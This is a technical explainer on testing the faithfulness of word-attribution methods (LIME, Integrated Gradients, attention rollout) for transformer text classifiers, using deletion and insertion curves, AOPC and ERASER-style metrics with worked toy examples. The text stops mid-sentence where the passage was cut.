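# Testing LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout with deletion curves on text classifiers

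## Word scores, faithfulness and the deletion curve

LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout are methods for explaining the decisions of text classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or newsgroup posts on different subjects. Each method gives every word in a text a score that is meant to show how much the word contributed to the classifier's decision. The three methods compute their scores differently and can give very different scores for the same sentence, so anyone who wants to rely on the scores needs a way to check them.

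The usual check on word scores is to remove words one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and rerun the classifier after each removal to measure its confidence in its original decision. If the decision depended on the highest-scoring words, confidence should fall fast. A deletion curve plots this confidence against the share of words removed.

### What a text classifier computes

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Film" is usually one token, while a rare word may become three or four. The classifier turns the sequence of tokens into one number per category, then rescales these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If a two-category sentiment classifier gives "positive" 0.90 and "negative" 0.10, it predicts "positive". A deletion test then tracks the probability of "positive" throughout the removals, even if the classifier's prediction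 changes to "negative" halfway through.

Most of the classifiers in this line of research are transformers, very often BERT, which Google released in 2018. A transformer is a stack of layers with the same structure (12 of them in BERT's standard size). Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token by mixing in information from the other tokens. Attention weights set the proportions of the mixture. In the notation of Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, layer $\ell$ takes the vectors $A^{\ell-1}$ from the layer before it and computes

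$$\alpha^{\ell,h} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^{\ell,h}(A^{\ell-1})\, K^{\ell,h}(A^{\ell-1})^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ are transformations that the model learned in training, $d$ is a scaling factor, and the softmax function turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. A text of $T$ tokens gives a table with $T$ rows and $T$ columns. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the weight of token $j$ in the new mixture for token $i$. Each layer has several such tables, one for each "attention head" $h$, and the standard-size BERT has 12 heads per layer. The layer then adds the old vectors to the mixture (a "skip connection") and passes the sum through a small network.

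Experiments on BERT often involve two special tokens, CLS and MASK. CLS, short for "classification", sits in front of every text and doesn't stand for any word. The classifier usually computes its probabilities from the final vector at the CLS position alone. Google's researchers trained BERT partly by replacing some of the words in a text with MASK and having the model predict them, so experimenters can use MASK as a ready-made blank in place of a word. Many instead use the padding token, which normally fills short texts up to a common length.

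An attribution is a list of scores, one per token. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one, and attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers. All three give post-hoc explanations, meaning they are applied after training to a model that wasn't designed to explain itself. In an example from Chen, Zheng and Ji's *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), a classifier labels the review "a waste of good performance" negative, and LIME's scores highlight "waste". This explanation looks sensible, but that doesn't show it's true of the classifier.

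### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction that most later work uses between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. "Waste" is a plausible explanation for a negative verdict because a person would have picked the same word. But if the classifier had learned from its training data that short reviews starting with "a" tend to be negative, an attribution that ranked "a" highest would be faithful even though it would look absurd to a reader.

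People often confuse how convincing an explanation is with how accurately it describes the model's reasoning, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but inaccurate explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, worse than one that is obviously nonsense.

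Jacovi and Goldberg derive some rules for testing from this. People shouldn't grade explanations for faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Explanations shouldn't be graded against answer keys written by people either, because those keys record what the model ought to have used, and an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Improved performance by people who use the explanations is also weak evidence of faithfulness. As a counterexample, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because highlighted punctuation indicates a wrong prediction, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the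 classifier made its decision.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up paper by the same two authors, rejects the objection that plausibility should count for something because an unconvincing explanation isn't much use. It argues that people consult an explanation to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded of the decision, even a correct one. A system built to be plausible therefore has a different goal from its user's, and the paper calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

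No one can look up a model's true reasoning, so faithfulness has to be tested indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on a handful of assumptions. Deletion tests rely on what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. If so, erasing the tokens a faithful attribution scores highest should change the decision, and erasing those it scores lowest should not. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption without endorsing it, and it's easy to find texts where it fails. In "a waste of good performance", the word "good" is part of the complaint, and the method of Chen and colleagues identified the phrase "waste of good" as the most important unit. An independent score for "good" can't capture that. A deletion test therefore supports a conclusion about faithfulness only to the extent that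 the words of the text contribute more or less independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must go wrong on some inputs. They want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. Deletion tests can at least express degrees, because they return a number.

### Building the curve

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier gives "a slow but gorgeous film" a probability of 0.90 for "positive". Attribution A ranks the words, from highest score to lowest, as gorgeous, but, film, a, slow. "Slow" comes last because it counts against a positive classification. Attribution B, from a second method, ranks them as a, film, but, slow, gorgeous.

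To draw the curve for A, the experimenter removes "gorgeous", runs the classifier on "a slow but film", and records 0.40. The experimenter then removes "but" as well, and repeats these steps until no words are left.

| Words removed | A removes | Probability of "positive" | B removes | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| 1 | gorgeous | 0.40 | a | 0.89 |
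| 2 | but | 0.30 | film | 0.86 |
| 3 | film | 0.28 | but | 0.80 |
| 4 | a | 0.27 | slow | 0.94 |
| 5 | slow | 0.50 | gorgeous | 0.50 |

A's curve drops at the first step and stays low. B's curve barely moves for three steps, then rises to 0.94 when "slow" is deleted and only "gorgeous" remains. On this evidence, A has the better ranking.

Both curves end at 0.50 because, after five removals, the classifier receives the same empty input in either order and returns the same probability. (If MASK tokens replaced the words, the final input would be five MASK tokens in either case.) This end value depends on the classifier, and another classifier might return 0.30 or 0.80 for an empty text. It also explains why A's curve rises from 0.27 to 0.50 at the end, so the rise doesn't indicate a flaw in A's ranking. The curves start at the same value because both begin with the complete sentence. Any difference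 between two attributions of the same text can therefore appear only between these endpoints.

In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to 467 discharge summaries of kidney-stone patients, many longer than 6,000 tokens. Their classifier predicted whether a patient's stay would exceed the median. They ranked the words of each summary by LIME weight, then recorded the predicted probability of a long stay as they progressively removed the top words. They used the area under the resulting curve to measure fidelity.

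An experimenter can remove a token by cutting it out and closing the gap, replacing it with a mask or padding token, blocking the other tokens' attention to it, or substituting another word. The choice of replacement operator matters because a review with half its words missing is unlike anything the classifier met in training, and some of the drop in confidence may occur because the input is unfamiliar.

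The idea came from image recognition. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used a heatmap to rank small regions of a picture, replaced them with random pixel values starting with the most relevant, and averaged the fall in the classifier's score over 5,040 pictures per data set. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the paired "deletion" and "insertion" metrics. They argued for automatic tests because a network may recognise cows by the grass around them, and agreement with a human's outline of the cow would then be the wrong standard.

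Samek and colleagues also ran a baseline with the regions in random order. A deletion curve is hard to interpret without one, because any classifier eventually loses confidence as more of its input is destroyed. On one of their three data sets, a heatmap method based on plain gradients did worse than random order.

### Areas under and over the curve

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the original prediction for a text $x$ of $N$ tokens. Let $x_{-k}$ be the text without its $k$ top-ranked tokens, and $x_{+k}$ the text with only those tokens.

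Deletion AUC is the area under the deletion curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{Deletion\ AUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_{-(k-1)}) + f(x_{-k})}{2}$$

Lower is better, because a good ranking makes the curve drop early. A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.838.

Insertion AUC goes the other way. The experimenter starts from a blank input and puts tokens back, highest-ranked first:

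$$\mathrm{Insertion\ AUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_{+(k-1)}) + f(x_{+k})}{2}$$

A higher insertion score is better, since a good ranking restores confidence early. Insertion and deletion can favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on image explanations, found that sharply focused heatmaps do better on deletion and spread-out ones do better on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real input and tests the classifier near it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank, far from any real picture. Petsiuk and colleagues used different blanks for the two metrics. They deleted regions by setting them to a constant value, but inserted them into a blurred copy of the picture because the classifier might mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon.

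AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drops. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define it as

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[f(x) - f(x_{-k})\right]$$

and higher is better. A's drops are 0.50, 0.60, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.40, which average 0.55. B's are 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, −0.04 and 0.40, which average 0.102. The last drop is the same for both, as it has to be.

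The definition of AOPC varies. Samek and colleagues start the sum at $k=0$, where the drop is zero by definition, and divide by the number of steps plus one, which would lower A's AOPC from 0.55 to 0.458. Subtracting the deletion AUC from the starting probability would give 0.90 − 0.39 = 0.51. All three conventions put A and B in the same order as long as every word is eventually removed, because the curves then share both end points. But an AOPC of 0.55 in one paper and 0.46 in another may come from the same curve. Samek and colleagues also stopped after 100 regions, 15.7% of the picture, so their AOPC covers only the beginning of the curve.

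More confusingly, some papers on text use the name AOPC for a single point on the curve rather than an area. Chen and colleagues define AOPC($k$) as the drop in probability after deleting the top $k$% of words, averaged over all the test texts. Han and colleagues use the same definition, compute it for $k$ from 10 to 90 in steps of 10, and report the area under those values.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and log-odds

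The most common single-cut measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text data sets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still describes the pair as widely adopted. For a set $R$ of top-scored tokens,

$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R \text{ alone})$$

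A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the classifier loses confidence when those tokens are removed. Sufficiency measures the loss of confidence when only those tokens are kept, so a low score is good and means, confusingly, that the tokens *are* sufficient.

If $R$ is "gorgeous" in the film example, removing it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The word alone gets 0.94, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04. The negative score means that the classifier is more confident about the fragment than about the full sentence, here because "slow" is gone. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, also measured a negative average sufficiency, −0.0572, on a BERT classifier of newsgroup posts, for scores based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up credit. Negative comprehensiveness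 is harder to dismiss, because it means that confidence rose when the supposedly decisive tokens were removed. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive if those tokens were the reason for the prediction.

Both measures depend on how many tokens go into $R$. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, used the top 20%. That is one word of the five-word film sentence, but about 155 of the 774 tokens in an average ERASER film review. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues compute each measure for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. Their formula is modelled on Samek and colleagues' AOPC, and they call these averages AOPC too. Three of the five cuts take 10% of the tokens or fewer, so the averages give most weight to the highest-ranked tokens. For comparison, DeYoung and colleagues also report the same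 averages for random scores, over ten runs.

Log-odds compares the two probabilities as a ratio. For $M$ test texts, with $\tilde{x}_i$ standing for text $i$ after the removal or masking of its top-scored tokens,

$$\mathrm{Log\text{-}odds} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{f(\tilde{x}_i)}{f(x_i)}$$

A more negative log-odds score is better. Removing "gorgeous" gives log(0.40/0.90), about −0.81 with natural logarithms. The name "log-odds" is a misnomer, because the formula uses probabilities, not odds. The logarithm gives extreme cases more weight. Falls from 0.90 to 0.01 and from 0.90 to 0.001 are nearly the same drop in probability, 0.890 and 0.899, but their log-odds are −4.5 and −6.8. A few texts whose probability falls almost to zero can therefore lower the average considerably.

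Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank attributions differently because they measure different things. If a review contains both "gorgeous" and "superb", either word may be enough to keep the classifier at "positive". An attribution that ranks "gorgeous" first then does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "superb" still supports the prediction after "gorgeous" is deleted. The reverse may happen with "not bad", where deleting "not" removes the positive prediction but keeping only "not" doesn't preserve it.

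Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that such reversals can occur even with a simple classifier. Their toy model has four input features, and adding a feature never lowers its output. They compared two explanations of the same prediction, with outputs scaled to probabilities. The explanation that names features 2 and 3 gets a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while the one that names features 3 and 4 gets 0.70 and 0.95. The first does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and the second does better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Shanklin and colleagues think that a better metric won't settle this, because a list of important tokens can be read in two ways. It may mean that the prediction depends on these tokens or that these tokens are enough for the prediction,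 and faithfulness in general doesn't favour either reading. The choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. That seems right, and it means that a method that leads on one of the two measures can't be assumed to lead on the other without checking.

### Removal orders and the second meaning of sufficiency

In the film table, words are removed from the highest score down, an order that Samek and colleagues named most-relevant-first. Experimenters also run the reverse, least-relevant-first. According to Han and colleagues, a good attribution has high AOPC and low log-odds under most-relevant-first, and the opposite under least-relevant-first. Deletion AUC should be low under most-relevant-first and high under least-relevant-first. Han and colleagues report both orders because results can depend on which one the experimenter picks.

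The figures for B show how much the removal order matters. An attribution C that ranks words by the size of their effect in either direction would give the order gorgeous, slow, but, film, a. "Slow" comes second because its effect is large, though negative. Least-relevant-first removal under C takes out a, film, but, slow, gorgeous, which is the sequence in the right half of the table. The same curve, with the same AOPC of 0.102, therefore counts against B and in favour of C. Read from bottom to top, it is also C's insertion curve, with 0.50 for the blank, 0.94 with "gorgeous" restored, and 0.90 for the full sentence. In text, insertion and least-relevant-first deletion are the same test, provided that both use the same kind of blank.

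Edin and colleagues use a second definition of sufficiency, the AOPC in least-relevant-first order. It is closely related to DeYoung and colleagues' definition. Removing the lowest-ranked words leaves the top of the ranking, so each step yields one of DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency scores, for an ever smaller $R$. Edin and colleagues average these scores over all the sizes, down to the empty text. For C that average is 0.102, whereas DeYoung and colleagues' score for its top word is −0.04. Lower is better on both definitions, but 0.40 of the 0.51 total behind that average comes from the empty text, whose score does not depend on C's ranking.

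## How LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout score words

The film example used made-up rankings, but real ones come from an explanation method. LIME and Integrated Gradients compute their rankings from the classifier's output, while attention rollout does not use it.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without looking inside it. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A classifier may be far too complicated to summarise as a whole, but a much simpler model may imitate it well enough on texts close to the one in question. LIME builds such a model in four steps:

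1. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the category to be explained.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from the words still present.

Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model. A positive coefficient means that copies with the word tend to get a higher probability than copies without it, and a negative coefficient means the reverse. LIME fits a separate linear model for each category it explains.

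In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $G$ is the set of linear models, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a candidate $g$ imitates the classifier $f$ near the text $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

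Here $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the same copy written as a list with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that is missing. $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text), and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight $\pi_x$ falls with distance. The term $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short. It is infinite if more than $K$ words have non-zero coefficients, and zero otherwise. Finding the best $K$ words would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit those $K$ coefficients by least squares. They used $K=10$ in their simulated tests. A full deletion curve needs a ranking of every word, so an experimenter has to raise $K$ or decide how to order the words whose coefficients are zero.

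In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of a prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism group. The scores revealed a real fault in the classifier, even though they look implausible to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words for any text, which made them simple enough to check directly. LIME recovered over 90% of the words that these classifiers used.

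### The default settings for text

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the LIME software as of October 2020. By default, LIME makes 5,000 copies of the text. For each copy, it picks a number between 1 and $d$ uniformly at random, where $d$ is the number of distinct words in the text, and removes that many distinct words, also chosen at random. It removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so LIME gives one score to each distinct word. Integrated Gradients and rollout instead score each position in the text separately, and a position often holds only part of a word. An experimenter has to reconcile these units before deleting anything.

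The weight of a copy depends only on the share $t$ of distinct words removed:

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

(The software lists this width as 25 because it multiplies distances by 100.) A copy that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. LIME is therefore only loosely local. The average copy lacks about half of the distinct words and still has substantial weight, so LIME depends on how the classifier behaves on the same kind of incomplete text that a deletion test uses. The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients, but this hardly matters with 5,000 copies and a few dozen distinct words.

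With a very wide kernel, where all copies count almost equally, Mardaoui and Garreau showed that the coefficient of word $j$ is roughly proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid w_j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}[f \mid w_k \text{ present}]$$

The first term is the classifier's average output over copies that keep word $j$, and the second is approximately the average for the other words. A word scores highly if the output is unusually high when the word is present. The analysis also gives sensible results for simple classifiers. For example, if a rule returns 1 when a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything", LIME gives these three words large scores and the rest scores near zero.

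### How much LIME's scores vary

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same text give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. The variation should be small for a short text. "A slow but gorgeous film" has five distinct words and only 32 possible combinations of present and missing words, so 5,000 copies cover them many times over. A review with 200 distinct words has about $10^{60}$ combinations, so 5,000 copies cover only a tiny fraction of them.

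Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how the number of copies affects LIME's explanations for BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They kept the classifiers and texts fixed, varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 copies. Average similarity was 84% and 82% on two data sets and 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. The explanations differed more for longer documents. On IMDB, with fewer than 4,000 copies, even small changes in the number produced very different explanations. Changing the number of copies also changes the random sample, so these figures mix two effects, and Burger and colleagues do not settle what causes the instability. They warn that earlier work with only 500 copies greatly overestimated how unstable LIME is at its usual setting.

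Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, but their guarantee is of little practical use because the number of copies it requires grows with $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default width, the exponential factor alone exceeds $10^{69}$. Real runs behave far better than the guarantee suggests. In Mardaoui and Garreau's plots of 100 default runs on short reviews, the scores clustered around the predicted values.

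LIME's scores still depend on the kernel width when it uses more copies. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they found a text in which the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tried five widths from 15 to 35, on the software's scale, with 5,000 copies each. On IMDB reviews, LIME's faithfulness, by that paper's measure, ranged from 67 to 79 and was highest at width 20. On HateXplain, a set of social-media posts labelled for hate speech, it ranged from 77.9 to 80.6. A single published result for LIME may therefore depend partly on a kernel width that the experimenter never varied.

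### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, started from the gradient, which measures how fast a model's output changes when one of its input numbers changes slightly. Words aren't numbers, so the method works on each token's starting vector, its embedding, which has 768 numbers in the standard-size BERT. Computing the gradient of the output with respect to these numbers takes one backward pass through the network.

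The plain gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 is what raised the output to 1. A classifier whose predicted probability is already close to 1 can be flat in the same way, because a small change to a decisive word barely changes the probability.

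Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for missing information, and moving in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient over the whole route and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For input number $i$, with input $x$ and baseline $x'$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

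where $F$ is the output to be explained and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, which accounts for the entire rise.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

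Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. The experimenter can check the accuracy for each text, thanks to a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If the film sentence gets 0.90 for "positive" and a blank version gets 0.50, the Integrated Gradients scores should add up to 0.40. If they don't, the approximation of the integral needs more points. LIME has no comparable check on its individual scores, although Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a user can measure how well the linear model fits the copies.

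### Two small examples

The function $f = x_1 x_2$ is like a classifier that needs both words of a phrase. Integrated Gradients scores the inputs at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ by following a straight line from a baseline of zero. Along this line both inputs equal $\alpha$, so the gradient with respect to $x_1$, which is $x_2$, also equals $\alpha$. The gradient averages 1/2 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1/2. By symmetry $x_2$ also gets 1/2, and the two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. Approximating the average with a 20-point sum gives 0.525 for each input, which makes the total 5% too high.

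For LIME, treat each input as a word that is on or off. The four possible texts have outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1. An unweighted least-squares fit gives

$$g = -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$$

so LIME's scores are also 1/2 each, though the fit misses every one of the four outputs by 1/4. A linear model can't express the fact that the words work only together.

The agreement depends on the weights. LIME's default kernel gives the full text a weight of 1, each one-word text 0.50 and the empty text only 0.0003. Fitting the four texts with these weights and no ridge penalty gives each word a score of almost exactly 1, because the empty text barely affects the fit and removing either word from the full text eliminates the whole output.

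The methods give different scores for another function that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss. Let $f$ be the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the input at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and the baseline again at zero. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because it increases both inputs together along a straight line from the baseline, and $x_1$ is the smaller number all along that line. But setting either input to zero on its own lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a deletion test would treat the two as equally important. An unweighted LIME fit over the four on/off combinations also scores them equally, at 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer their answer to an even split.

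### Choosing a baseline

Integrated Gradients scores words relative to a baseline input. A black image can be the baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings. No word has such an embedding, but they argue that zero is a natural choice for a word with no importance, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. They used this baseline to explain a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The scores showed that the network treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical question and the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

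Later work on BERT-like models often uses the embedding of MASK or of the padding token as the baseline. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) prefers MASK, arguing that the padding embedding is untrained and so might happen to lie close to some meaningful word, while the model has learned to treat MASK as a stand-in for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers MASK, but suggests nearly the opposite reason, that the padding embedding may have changed during training. Its measurements of the model's output on each baseline are more useful than either explanation, because Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. For sequences of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with MASK and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, the two outputs were similar, at 1.36 and 1.40.

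If $F$ is a probability and the classifier has two categories, a blank text can't have a near-zero output for both. An experimenter can instead explain the logit, the raw number that the classifier computes for a category before rescaling to probabilities. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) used eight versions of Integrated Gradients, one for each combination of probability or logit, zero or MASK baseline, and 100 or 1,000 steps.

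Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline for the special tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps CLS, the end marker and any padding the same in the baseline as in the input. Their embeddings don't change between the two, so their scores are zero. It replaces the remaining embeddings with zeros, MASK, padding or the average of all the model's embeddings. It also describes a variant that gives each word its own baseline, with only that word masked. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, this variant would give each input 1 instead of 1/2, and the scores would add up to 2.

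MASK makes sense only for a model trained with it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for this reason, and notes that autoregressive models, which learn by predicting the next token, have no trained equivalent. Zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs for these models. Even with MASK, the points between the blank and the word are blends of the two that don't correspond to any token. Integrated Gradients thus avoids LIME's sentences with missing words, but it has to run the model on inputs that no written text could produce.

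### From embedding numbers to one score per token

The formula yields a score for every number in every embedding, 768 for each token in standard BERT, while a deletion test needs one per token. The usual step, which *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* follows, is to add them up. This equals the dot product of the averaged gradient with the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline's:

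$$\mathrm{score}_t = (e_t - e_t')\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_t} F\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ contain the embeddings of all the tokens in the text and in the baseline, and $e_t$ and $e_t'$ are the embeddings of token $t$. The sum keeps the sign, and the token scores still add up to the difference in output.

Some researchers summarise gradient vectors by their length instead of adding up their entries. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that lengths are never negative, so they can't separate words that support a prediction from words that oppose it. Using lengths can also change how the words rank. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and Integrated Gradients gave one token 0.4 and −0.3 and another 0.1 and 0.2. The sums are 0.1 and 0.3, which puts the second token higher, but the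 lengths are 0.50 and 0.22, which puts the first token higher.

### Attention rollout

After a few layers, the vector at the position of "film" also contains much information about the other words. An attention weight in a late layer therefore applies to a mixture of words rather than a single original word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to trace the weights back to the input.

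The first step is to average the attention tables of all the heads in a layer, which gives one table $W$. The skip connection comes next. If $V$ stands for the vectors that enter the layer, the output is roughly

$$V + WV = (W + I)V$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Half of each token's new vector thus counts as its own old vector, in every layer and for every text. Finally, rollout multiplies the tables of all $L$ layers:

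$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

The multiplication sums over every path that information could take from an input token to a final position, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. For a classifier that reads only the final CLS vector, the scores are the CLS row of $R$.

For a worked example, take two layers and three tokens, CLS, $w_1$ and $w_2$. After mixing in the identity, the rows are:

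| Row | Weight on CLS | Weight on $w_1$ | Weight on $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, CLS | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| First layer, $w_1$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First layer, $w_2$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Second layer, CLS | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the second layer, CLS takes 0.6 from its own position and 0.4 from the position of $w_2$. Its rollout row is therefore

$$0.6\,(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1) + 0.4\,(0,\ 0.3,\ 0.7) = (0.36,\ 0.30,\ 0.34)$$

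Rollout gives the two words similar scores, 0.30 for $w_1$ and 0.34 for $w_2$. In the last layer alone, the CLS row before mixing is (0.2, 0, 0.8), which gives 0 to $w_1$ and 0.8 to $w_2$. Rollout still gives $w_1$ a score because information from $w_1$ had already entered both other positions in the first layer. Of the 0.30 for $w_1$, 0.18 arrives through the CLS position and 0.12 through the position of $w_2$.

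Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. For comparison, they replaced one token at a time with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Across 2,000 sentences, final-layer rollout scores had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, compared with 0.29 for final-layer attention. Attention in the first layer, where information from different tokens has hardly begun to mix, did almost as well as rollout, at 0.69. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, rollout's correlation with input gradients across 100 sentences was only 0.13, compared with 0.54 on the verb task.

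### What rollout leaves out

The rollout formula contains only attention weights and the identity matrix. Neither has negative entries, so the entries of $R$ can't be negative either. "Slow" and "gorgeous" may both get high scores in the film sentence, and we can't tell from the scores that "slow" counts against "positive" and "gorgeous" counts for it.

The formula also has no term for the predicted category, so a user gets the same scores when asking why the classifier predicted "positive" as when asking why it didn't predict "negative". Reversing the sign of every number in a two-category classifier's final layer would swap its predictions but leave all the rollout scores unchanged. Researchers soon built class-specific alternatives, such as the method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which combines attention with gradients. Experiments on BERT have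 since measured how much ignoring the category weakens the explanations.

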